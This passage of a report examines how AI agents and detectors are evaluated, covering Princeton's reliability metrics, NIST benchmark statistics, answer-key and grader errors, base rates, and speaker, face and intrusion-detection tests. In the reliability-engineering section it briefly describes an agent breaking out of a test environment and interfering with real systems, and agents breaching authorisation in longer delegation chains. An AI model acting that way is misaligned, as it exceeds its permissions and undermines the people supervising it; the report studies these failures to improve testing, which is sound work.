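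The correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency across the 15 agents is only 0.43, and with so few agents the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. The correlation is also hard to interpret because an agent that repeatedly fails counts as consistent. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in only 20.5% of its runs but had an outcome consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. It is the least accurate agent, and leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.66. The four most accurate agents have outcome consistencies of 0.81 to 0.87 over both benchmarks, while the ten in the middle have 0.55 to 0.73. Consistency therefore seems to have risen with accuracy among the best models, which is more hopeful than the paper's description of it as low across all models.

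In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues reply that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They admit that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect progress to slow because going from 99% to 99.9% may be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That is a reasonable guess, but the study has no data on agents near those levels. Their case is stronger because they chose the metrics before running the experiments, so they could not have picked the ones that showed slow progress.

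Consistency is also not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless, and an agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues sensibly suggest that users reweight or drop metrics that don't suit their purpose, but this makes the single overall score less meaningful. The ranking by overall score is already odd in places. On GAIA, an agent that answers 26% of questions correctly has an overall reliability of 0.82, ahead of GPT-5.5, which answers 63% correctly. Buyers would do better to look at accuracy and the individual metrics that matter for their work.

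A bigger weakness is that the tests are narrow. The two benchmarks have only 191 tasks in total, and the difference between GPT-5.5's scores on them shows how much the choice of task matters. The choice of scaffold matters too, and the study used only one for each benchmark. On CORE-Bench, a set of scientific programming tasks, Princeton found that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the scaffold it had used before. That result is about accuracy, but a scaffold that retries failed calls or checks its own work could easily change consistency and robustness as well.

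### Bringing in reliability engineering

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) seek to restore the parts of the classical definition of reliability that the Princeton metrics leave out. They argue that a claim of reliability means nothing without a definition of failure, a statement of operating conditions, and documented evidence. They also accept the case for measures beyond average accuracy and recommend all-of-k reporting, the idea behind pass^k.

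Their definition of failure is stricter than a benchmark's. A correct result counts as a failure if the agent reached it through invalid reasoning or by breaking a rule. An agent succeeds if it notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. The researchers sort failures into four levels: a technical component, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the wider network and its governance. An agent that breaks out of a test environment may fail at all four. It finds a way out, doesn't stop at the boundary, interferes with real systems, and exposes poor supervision of the test.

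A system can also fail when each of its parts seems to work. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. To anticipate such failures, Pan and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis, a method in which engineers list how each part or connection can fail, what would cause the failure, how people would notice it and what would limit the damage.

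They also adapt accelerated testing, in which engineers put a product under unusual stress so that rare failures appear sooner. For an AI system, the stress might be heavier use, misleading inputs or deliberate errors. Princeton's fault injection is a mild version. Another method, reliability growth, treats each retraining or rule change as a repair and tracks whether failures become less frequent afterwards. Any such change also requires retesting the affected parts, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer apply.

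Failure rates need a denominator, which reports of AI incidents usually lack. Three deleted databases would be alarming in 1,000 tasks but might not be in a billion. Pan and colleagues want operators to record how much work their agents do, in task-hours or tool calls, much as makers of self-driving cars record miles.

Adding a second agent to check the first may help less than engineers expect. If two agents each fail on 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 1%. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail on the same tasks. If they always did, both would fail on 10%. In the same experiments, some systems breached authorisation more often as agents delegated work down a longer chain, even while completing more of their tasks.

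## How certain a test result is

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of its runs on the airline tasks in the Princeton study, but there were only 26 tasks. Another 26 of the same kind could easily have produced a score of 70% or 90%. This is the tester's uncertainty about the whole result, not the system's uncertainty about a single output. In early 2026, NIST addressed the problem in AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmark scores, and AI 800-2, a draft guide to running benchmark tests.

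### These questions, or questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators call accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included. One score can estimate both, but it is a less certain estimate of generalized accuracy, because the benchmark's questions may happen to be easier or harder for the system than similar questions usually are.

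GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. If a model answers each one once and gets 80% right, the usual calculation starts by counting each answer as 1 or 0. The standard deviation of the results is then

√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4

Dividing by the square root of the number of questions gives the standard error, the typical gap between the measured score and the true figure:

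0.4 ÷ √198 = 0.028

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 5.6 percentage points, so it runs from 74.4% to 85.6%. ("Confidence" here is a property of the tester's method, which should produce intervals containing the true figure in 95% of tests.)

According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, this calculation is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. The 0.4 includes differences between questions, and luck in choosing the questions can't affect a score on a fixed set. Take a model that answers 118 of the 198 questions correctly every time and has an even chance on each of the other 80. Its average score is 79.8%, and these are its 95% intervals in percentage points:

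| Runs of each question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.4 | ±5.6 |
| 5 | ±2.0 | ±3.9 |
| 10 | ±1.4 | ±3.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.4 |

Running the test enough times removes all the uncertainty about how the model does on those 198 questions. Uncertainty about how it would do on other questions remains, so the interval for generalized accuracy never gets narrower than ±3.4 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 2,300 questions with many runs of each, or about 6,200 with one run of each. A tester who has made only one run can't fill in the first column, because a single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model would get that question wrong every time.

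Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST notes in discussing GPQA-Diamond. The model that scores higher on the test may not be the better one at science. Still, checking whether two models' intervals overlap is overcautious if both answered the same questions. If one model does about four points better on easy and hard questions alike, that difference hardly depends on which questions were in the test. The tester should calculate the difference on each question, then calculate the interval from those differences.

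NIST lets the evaluator choose between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the evaluator should state which one a result refers to. An engineer who reruns a fixed test after every software update to check whether anything broke needs benchmark accuracy. A buyer nearly always needs generalized accuracy, and even that may not be enough. The interval does not account for the fact that benchmark questions are not a random sample of all the questions in a subject, or that a buyer's customers may ask about something else.

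The same calculation works for any score that is an average over questions, including the Brier score. It doesn't work for ECE, which is biased upwards in small tests.

### Ability and difficulty

Keller and colleagues demonstrate a method that is established in other fields but uncommon in AI testing, the generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM. In its simplest form, it gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

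log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance of being right. A system with an ability of 1.4 has about an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1.4 and a 17% chance at difficulty 3. Exam boards use a similar model to compare candidates who sat different papers.

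The model is "linear" because it only adds and subtracts, and "generalized" because it does so with log-odds, which keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 100%. It is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed quantities but difficulties as random draws from a larger population, usually one shaped like a bell curve. Once evaluators have estimated how widely difficulty varies, they can calculate a system's generalized accuracy by averaging its chance of success over the whole population of questions. If difficulties average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the system with an ability of 1.4 has a generalized accuracy of about 70%. That is lower than its 80% on a question of average difficulty, because it loses more on the hard questions than it gains on the easy ones.

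Evaluators can also use a GLMM to split the variation in results into two parts. Variance between questions comes from the system doing better on some questions than on others, and variance within questions comes from it answering the same question differently from run to run. For the model in the table, the variance of a single answer is about 0.16, with 0.06 between questions and 0.10 within them. All the variance is between tasks for an agent that always fails the same two tasks in ten and solves the rest, and within tasks for one that solves each task 80% of the time.

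The researchers applied the method to 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general-knowledge questions in several languages). Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables of data) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether an argument is logically valid), had nearly the same average score, roughly 83%. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions than between logic questions.

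Extra runs would do more to narrow the interval for Formal Fallacies, while the table task needs more questions. An engineer trying to fix the failures could look for a common feature in the table questions that models usually miss. This is less promising for Formal Fallacies, where failures are more scattered. The scatter may be partly because each question has only two possible answers, so a model that can't follow an argument will still be right in about half its runs.

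On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave about the same scores as simpler methods but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. In the simple version of the model, these are the main ones:

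- Difficulty follows the assumed curve. Evaluators can plot the estimated difficulties and look for a second hump or a cluster of impossible questions.
- A question that is hard for one system is hard for all of them. A system that has already seen some of the questions in training would violate this, and so would one that is strong in chemistry and weak in physics. Evaluators can look for systems that repeatedly succeed where the model predicts failure.
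- Answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known. Questions about the same table or passage may break this assumption, and evaluators can check whether systems tend to fail them together.

The simple interval is also too narrow when the third assumption fails. If the 198 questions came in 66 groups of three, and a system always passed or failed all three questions in a group, the test would contain only 66 independent results. The interval would be about ±9.7 points instead of ±5.6.

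Evaluators can also check a fitted GLMM by comparing results simulated from it with the real ones, or by comparing its estimate with a plain average. Keller and colleagues found that the two estimates of generalized accuracy are similar when the model suits the data, so a large gap suggests that it doesn't. I would trust the narrower intervals only if evaluators had published these checks.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

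If a test marks correct answers as wrong, adding more questions only narrows the interval around the wrong figure. Cuadron and colleagues (2025), whose findings the Princeton study relied on, found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Some had wrong answer keys, and others had ambiguous instructions.

Errors like these make a confident, correct system look overconfident. For example, an agent would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 95% confidence on 80 tasks and solved 76 of them, and reported 20% confidence on another 20 and solved four. The second column shows what happens if a faulty key marks eight of the 76 successes as failures.

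| | Correct key | Faulty key |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.08 |
| Brier score | 0.070 | 0.142 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Accuracy falls by a tenth, but the Brier score doubles. This fits Princeton University's warning to NIST that benchmark errors can distort measures of reliability more severely than they distort accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was higher for every agent on the sound tasks. Predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, which makes sense. A wrong answer key fails an agent in every run, so its results still agree across runs. It also fails the agent whether or not conditions change, so it has little effect on a robustness ratio.

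The wrong keys may not have caused all of the apparent overconfidence. The 26 sound tasks may be easier, and an agent that always reports 95% confidence looks better calibrated on easy tasks. Correcting the faulty keys and marking the same 50 tasks again would separate the two explanations. Discarding tasks also makes the result less precise. At 80% accuracy, a single run of 50 tasks gives an interval of about ±11 points, and a single run of 26 gives about ±15.

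Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. If a key marks 3% of correct answers wrong, a perfect system will score about 97%, so the test can't show that a system is 99% accurate. A quick way to find such errors is to reread the failures in which the system was most confident. In the example above, the system was 95% confident in 12 of the answers marked wrong, and the key was wrong about eight of them. Rechecking failures alone can only raise the score, so testers need to recheck some of the successes too. GLMM difficulty estimates can also help find key errors by identifying questions that nearly every system gets wrong.

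### Checking an automated grader

Many tests, such as those that ask for an essay or a long conversation, have no simple answer key. A language model often marks the output instead, and its mistakes affect measured calibration in the same way as a faulty key. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare the model's marks with human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using several graders or marking schemes and measuring how well they agree.

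The raw agreement rate can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If a person and a grader each pass 80 of 100 answers, they will agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, accounts for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two agree on 90 answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

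The Network also mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of human marks to correct a large number of automated ones. Say an automated grader passes 76% of 10,000 answers. People then mark another 500 answers and pass 81%, while the grader passes 77% of the same 500. The grader is four points too strict on that sample, so the corrected score is 76 + 4, or 80%.

The value of this method depends on how good the grader is. If the grader and the people disagree on 12% of the 500 answers, the corrected score has an interval of about ±3.1 points, hardly better than the ±3.4 from the human marks alone. If they disagree on only 5%, the interval shrinks to about ±2.1. Both calculations treat the human marks as correct, so if people often mark the same answer differently, the evaluator should report that too.

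According to Princeton's submission, the language model that judged safety in its study had to quote evidence from the transcript for each violation. This makes it easier to catch violations reported by mistake, but it doesn't help find those the judge missed. For simple outputs, the Network advises evaluators to consider using a fixed rule instead of a language model, because a rule always gives the same output the same mark.

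### How many clean trials it takes

Rare failures need far larger tests than average accuracy does. If a system fails in each trial with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers conventionally rule out any failure rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

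(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system passes all n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system that passes all 198 questions in a test could still fail about once in 66. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, about 47,000 with one failure, or about 63,000 with two.

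Even a system that meets the target may not pass. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. One that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance, so a developer who wants to prove a claim needs a system considerably more reliable than claimed.

The Princeton researchers want 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes autonomous work. Demonstrating that would take between 3,000 and 300,000 tasks without an error, and their two benchmarks contain 191. Aviation's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. No test programme can run that long, so engineers also have to rely on evidence about how the aircraft works.

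The trials must also be independent. Running 30 tasks 1,000 times each produces 30,000 trials, but if failures depend on the task, the tester has learned about only 30 tasks. The system could still fail on about one in ten of the other tasks it might meet. If a grader detects only 80% of failures, the tester needs 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000. If the grader also wrongly fails one good result in 100, people will have to check hundreds of false failures.

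### NIST's draft guidance

AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance for technical staff who test language models and agents on automated benchmarks. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. Princeton's submission addressed the draft practice by practice.

| Stage | In the draft | What Princeton asked NIST to add |
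|---|---|---|
| Choosing a test | Define the objective and select benchmarks that meet it | Make reliability an objective alongside capability, and prefer benchmarks that allow repeated runs and changed conditions |
| Running it | Design for fair comparison, realism and reasonable cost; track results; debug | Require several runs, vary wording and conditions, and ask systems for their confidence |
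| Reporting it | Quantify uncertainty, consider giving results for each question, and qualify claims | Report worst outcomes and the severity of failures, and don't treat one run as proof of reliable capability |

The draft already identifies two sources of uncertainty, the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of questions. Princeton wants evaluators to report how much each contributes. AI 800-3, which NIST released in February while comments were still open, separates the same two sources and provides a way to do that.

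Asking systems for their confidence would be a bigger change. Princeton University says the draft doesn't mention this, so an evaluator could follow every practice in it and still learn nothing about calibration. The draft does mention the number of runs, but mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton argues that repeated runs are essential because consistency is worth measuring for its own sake.

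It is reasonable to object that the Princeton protocol requires a lot of testing. It needs at least twelve runs of each task to cover repeated runs, rewordings, tool faults and changed formats. Asking for confidence adds only one question at the end of each task, so it would make sense for NIST to include that even if it leaves the rest optional.

The draft describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a system did, as an emerging practice. Princeton wants NIST to treat this as a precondition for any serious safety review. In τ-bench, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

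NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026. The Network's guide, completed in July, still linked to the January draft. On 24 November, NIST released another draft, on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks. It is open for comment until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

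## Thresholds, base rates and false alarms in threat detection

Most benchmarks contain many right and many wrong answers. But nearly every case that a system checks for network intruders or hidden guns is harmless, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

### One threat in 10,000

Suppose a detector flags 99% of threats and 1% of harmless cases, and one case in 10,000 is a threat. These are its results on a million cases:

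| | Threats | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. Better detection would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 threats would still raise 9,999 false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be real. Running a second detector with the same error rates as the original detector on the flagged cases would have about the same effect, provided the two detectors' errors were independent.

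When threats are rare, a system that can't detect them can still score well on most of the measures described so far. The detector above is 99% accurate, but one that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. A forecaster who gave every case a 0.01% chance of being a threat would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.0001. Prediction sets containing only "harmless" would have 99.99% coverage.

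AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still be unusable when attacks are rare. In *VX-One*, a developer's test of his own intrusion detector, Santillana (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.983 on one set of network traffic. To catch 95% of the attacks in that set, the detector had to flag 12% of the harmless traffic. At that threshold, if attacks made up 0.01% of traffic, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

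If one case in 10,000 is a threat, a tester who sampled real cases at random would need about a million of them to find 100 threats. Testers therefore usually add threats until they make up a large share of the data, often half. This works well for measuring the detection rate, which depends only on the threats, and the false alarm rate, which depends only on the harmless cases. It works poorly for finding out how often cases given a particular probability will be threats in real use, because threats are much rarer there than in the test data.

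### When 90% means 0.09%

Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on test data that is half threats and half harmless cases. Of the cases it scores at 90%, nine are threats for every harmless one, so the odds are 9 to 1. To convert the score to another base rate, an engineer rescales the odds:

odds in use = odds in the test × (base-rate odds in use ÷ base-rate odds in the test)

The base-rate odds were 1 to 1 in the test and are 1 to 9,999 in use. The new odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

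| Score on balanced data | Odds | Probability with one threat in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.01% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.09% |
| 99% | 99 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 50% |

This is the same operation as dividing the odds by 16 in the study of 100 conjectures, except that the divisor comes from the base rates instead of past results.

The table also shows that small differences between scores near 100% matter a great deal. In use, an alarm scored at 99.9% is probably false, while one scored at 99.99% is about as likely to be real as false, even though the two scores differ little on balanced data. Checking that scores of 99.99% are that accurate would take tens of thousands of cases with such scores, and few test sets have that many.

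The correction assumes that only the proportion of threats changes. Threats and harmless cases must each look the same in use as they did in the test, meaning that P(x | threat) and P(x | harmless) stay the same, where x is what the detector observes. A new kind of attack breaks this assumption. Santillana makes this point about a test in which a new attack appeared and ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40. The assumption also fails if the harmless cases in the test were unusually easy. The engineer also has to know the base rate in use. If threats are ten times rarer than assumed, the corrected probabilities will be up to ten times too high.

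### Setting a threshold from costs

An alarm that is correct 1% of the time may still be worth having. Opening 100 bags to find one bomb is a good use of a few hours of a baggage inspector's time, but freezing 100 bank accounts to stop one small fraud probably does more harm than good.

If p is the probability of a threat, ignoring the case costs p × (cost of a miss) on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The alarm is the cheaper choice when

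p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the right threshold for raising an alarm is a threat probability of 1/11, or about 9%. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold is about 0.1%. Many systems come with a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two errors are equally harmful.

The formula works only if the probability is calibrated at the base rate found in actual use. It also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, although the hundredth of the day may do more harm than the first if it makes staff stop responding. If a team can investigate only 20 alarms a day, the threshold may depend on that limit rather than on the formula.

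### NIST's speaker recognition evaluations

NIST has tested for decades whether systems can support this kind of decision. Its first speaker recognition evaluation, in 1996, involved ten systems and 4,000 trials (Greenberg, 2024, *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*). NIST has held about 20 since, and recent ones have had hundreds of systems and millions of trials. The latest, SRE24, drew 11 teams from 26 sites (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*).

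In each trial, a system compares a recording of a known person with a second recording and judges whether the same person speaks in both. The NIST (2024) evaluation plan requires a log-likelihood ratio instead of a yes or no. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the second recording is if the known person is speaking than if someone else is. It doesn't include the base rate, so users can supply their own and multiply the base-rate odds by the likelihood ratio to get the odds that the speaker is the same.

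NIST then sets the costs and the base rate itself. It assigns a miss and a false alarm the same cost and assumes that the known person is speaking in 1% of cases, and then in 0.5%. The cost of a system's decisions is

normalised cost = miss rate + β × false alarm rate

β = (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

These values give a β of 99 at the first setting and 199 at the second. At the first setting, a system that misses 30% of the true matches and falsely accepts 0.2% of the others has a cost of 0.30 + 99 × 0.002, or about 0.50. A system that rejects everybody misses every match, so its cost is 1 at both settings. The official score is the average of the costs at the two settings.

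The same numbers determine the threshold. Accepting a match has the lower expected cost when the LR is above β, so NIST applies that threshold to the submitted scores and calls the result the actual cost. It also calculates the minimum cost, using the threshold that would have given the lowest cost on those scores. The difference between the two measures the loss from poor calibration. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) likewise describes calibration as the ability to set a threshold well.

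Two teams have published their detection costs for the audio part of SRE24. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24* (Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues) describes a joint entry from Johns Hopkins University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) describes the ABC team's entry. "Fixed" means NIST specified the training data, and "open" means teams could add their own.

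| | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| JHU-MIT, fixed | 0.547 | 0.574 |
| JHU-MIT, open | 0.318 | 0.366 |
| ABC, fixed | 0.514 | 0.530 |
| ABC, open | 0.380 | 0.387 |

Poor calibration added between 2% and 15% to the cost. JHU-MIT's open entry separated speakers better than ABC's, but it lost more performance to miscalibration.

Good calibration on this scale took some luck, because it relied on recordings NIST provided of 20 people who resembled those in the test. JHU-MIT used the recordings both to adapt its systems and to calibrate the scores. For one system, the team later compared several ways of calibrating the scores, and the minimum cost was 0.635 in every case.

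| How the team calibrated the scores | Actual cost |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.930 |
| On people held out from the adaptation | 0.637 |
| On the same people used for the adaptation | 1.030 |
| A blend of methods | 0.745 |

Calibrating the system on familiar speakers made it perform worse than leaving it uncalibrated, and slightly worse than rejecting everyone. The system separated familiar speakers more easily than unfamiliar ones, so the calibration made it overconfident. The team couldn't tell before the test which method would work, so it used blends in its entries as a hedge. A test that reported only minimum cost or AUROC would have given all four versions nearly the same score.

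In the previous evaluation, most of the leading audio systems were well calibrated, even though many trials compared different languages or compared phone calls with video. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) found much larger calibration errors in systems that combined voices with faces, and traced them mainly to the face component. Combining voice and face still lowered the overall detection cost considerably.

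NIST writes the rules, supplies the recordings and keeps the answers, but teams process the data on their own computers and send in the scores. The rules forbid teams to listen to the recordings, and NIST has to trust them to comply. NIST's summary of the results omits the teams' names, so the figures in both tables come from the teams' own papers.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Actual cost tests calibration only at the thresholds NIST chose. The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, covers all of them at once:

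Cllr = ½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker trials + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker trials)

A system that always reports an LR of 1, meaning the recordings are no evidence either way, has a Cllr of 1. An LR of 99 receives a penalty of 0.01 if the recordings are of the same speaker and 6.6 if they are of different speakers. Cllr is another form of the log score that uses base-2 logarithms and gives same-speaker and different-speaker trials equal weight, as if the base rate were 50%.

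Like the Brier score, Cllr can be split into parts that measure discrimination and calibration. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022) explains that the discrimination part is the minimum Cllr that can be reached by rescaling the scores without changing their order. The rest of the Cllr is calibration loss.

Cumani and colleagues calibrated the same open-condition system in several ways, and their results show why both costs are useful. The system's minimum cost was 0.397 and its minimum Cllr was 0.195.

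| Calibration method | Actual cost | Actual Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tuned to a 1% base rate | 0.398 | 0.230 |
| A statistical model of the two score distributions | 0.401 | 0.203 |

Logistic regression was almost perfect at NIST's thresholds but less accurate at other thresholds. A phone bank that expects nearly every caller to be genuine would use a very different threshold, so the second method would probably suit it better than logistic regression.

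Cllr is also the standard measure in several forensic fields, where an expert reports a likelihood ratio and leaves the base rate to the court. In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, a study of tests for whether two texts have the same author, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) point out that nobody has established what a good Cllr is, only that a value of 1 is uninformative. They add that calibration data should resemble the case, which is hard to arrange for a disputed text such as a threatening letter.

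### Face recognition at a fixed false match rate

Developers of face recognition algorithms choose their own scales for similarity scores. One algorithm may give a strong match a score of 6,803, and another may give it 0.41. NIST doesn't ask for likelihood ratios in its face tests, so it has to make the scores comparable in another way.

In one-to-one tests, the algorithm compares two photographs that may show the same person and gives the pair a score. NIST uses the scores for pairs of different people to set a threshold that only a chosen share of those pairs reach. That share is the false match rate, the face recognition term for the false alarm rate. NIST then applies the threshold to pairs that do show the same person and reports the share that fall below it, the miss rate, separately for different kinds of photograph. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses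 with updated algorithm* reports that, in one update, an algorithm from the developer ROC had the fourth-lowest miss rate on pairs of mugshots and the fifth-lowest on pairs of border photographs.

NIST sets each algorithm's threshold using the test's own answers, much as it does for the minimum cost in speaker recognition. This is a fair way to compare algorithms, but it tests only discrimination, meaning how well they separate matches from non-matches. An airport that used a developer's recommended threshold would get the advertised false match rate only if its cameras and passengers resembled the developer's data. The rate can also differ between groups of people at the same threshold. A 2019 NIST study often found that it differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

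One-to-many searches, such as a police search of mugshots, make false matches much more likely. A threshold that wrongly matches one pair in a million produces an average of one false match per search of a million photographs. If the comparisons are independent, 63% of searches for someone who isn't in the collection return at least one wrong person. NIST measures misses by searching for people who are in the collection and counting the searches that don't return their photograph with a score at or above the threshold.

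### What counts as a detected intrusion

Face and speaker tests have a clear unit, the pair being compared, but researchers have never agreed on one for intrusion detection. In 1998 and 1999 the US defence research agency DARPA paid for the first large independent tests of intrusion detectors. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory generated artificial traffic meant to resemble a military network and launched hundreds of attacks in it. In the first round, at ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of attacks of the kinds found in the training data, but did much worse on new kinds.

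In a 2000 critique, John McHugh argued that Lincoln Laboratory had not shown that its harmless traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that set off false alarms, so readers could infer little about any real network from the false alarm figures. He also objected to the unit of measurement, because a false alarm rate requires a count of the occasions on which an alarm could have gone off, and that count differs between detectors that examine packets, connections and whole sessions. In 2003 Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found that a routine field in the attack packets sometimes held values that never appeared in the harmless traffic, so a detector could score well by picking up a quirk of the simulation.

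In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) found similar problems when they audited newer detectors, which treat a computer's activity as a network of linked programs, files and connections and flag the suspicious items. They examined the published code of nine such detectors and ran four. One of them, ThreaTrace, raised 994 alarms among 357,173 items in a standard recording of an attacked computer. Moon and colleagues scored these alarms in four ways, using two lists of which items belonged to the attack, one supplied with ThreaTrace and the other with a rival detector, Orthrus.

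| List of attack items | Items on the list | Alarms on a listed item | Score with credit for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's | 12,852 | 7 of 994 (0.7%) | 12,847 of 13,690 (93.8%) |
| Orthrus's | 46 | 9 of 994 (0.9%) | 26 of 704 (3.7%) |

ThreaTrace's published scoring method uses its own list and counts a listed item as detected if an alarm went off within two links of it, which is how 994 alarms could produce 12,847 successes. False alarms within two links of a listed item are not counted.

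Such credit is partly justified, since an analyst who investigates an alarm may find the attack nearby. But when Moon and colleagues looked at the false alarms of another detector, Velox, they found that comparable harmless items were often close to the attack too. ThreaTrace did worse than chance by its own list, which covers 3.6% of all items. Its 994 alarms hit seven listed items, while the same number placed at random would have hit about 36. By Orthrus's list, the same alarms did about 70 times better than chance. Moon and colleagues don't say which list is right, and their comparison doesn't depend on it. When they switched from ThreaTrace's list to Orthrus's on the same recording, the share of correct alarms from a fourth detector, MAGIC, fell from 94.4% to less than 0.1%.

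Four of the nine programs also used the test answers to choose which version of the model, or which threshold, to report. Moon and colleagues retrained Orthrus and Velox 40 times on each of two recordings and compared the version with the best test score against the final version. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how many attacks a detector finds at each level of precision (the share of alarms that are real). Average scores were between 0.16 and 0.33 lower for the final version, which was chosen without the test answers. On one recording, Velox dropped from 0.755 to 0.423. The ranking of the two detectors stayed the same on each recording.

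Several detectors set the threshold at the highest score seen in a period of harmless activity. If that period contains n items and nothing changes afterwards, a new harmless item has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding the threshold, which is similar to the reasoning in conformal prediction. The amount of data therefore sets the false alarm rate, even if nobody intended it to. In one experiment, using smaller samples of one model's harmless data raised its typical number of false alarms from 2 to 464, although the model and its scores had not changed.

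Even a properly computed summary score may not show how many items an analyst would have to check. One version of Orthrus scored a respectable 0.501, but an analyst working down its list of suspicious items would have reached the last attack at number 6,754. Moon and colleagues want researchers to report what a detector finds within a fixed number of alarms, to choose thresholds without using the test answers, and to publish the scores.

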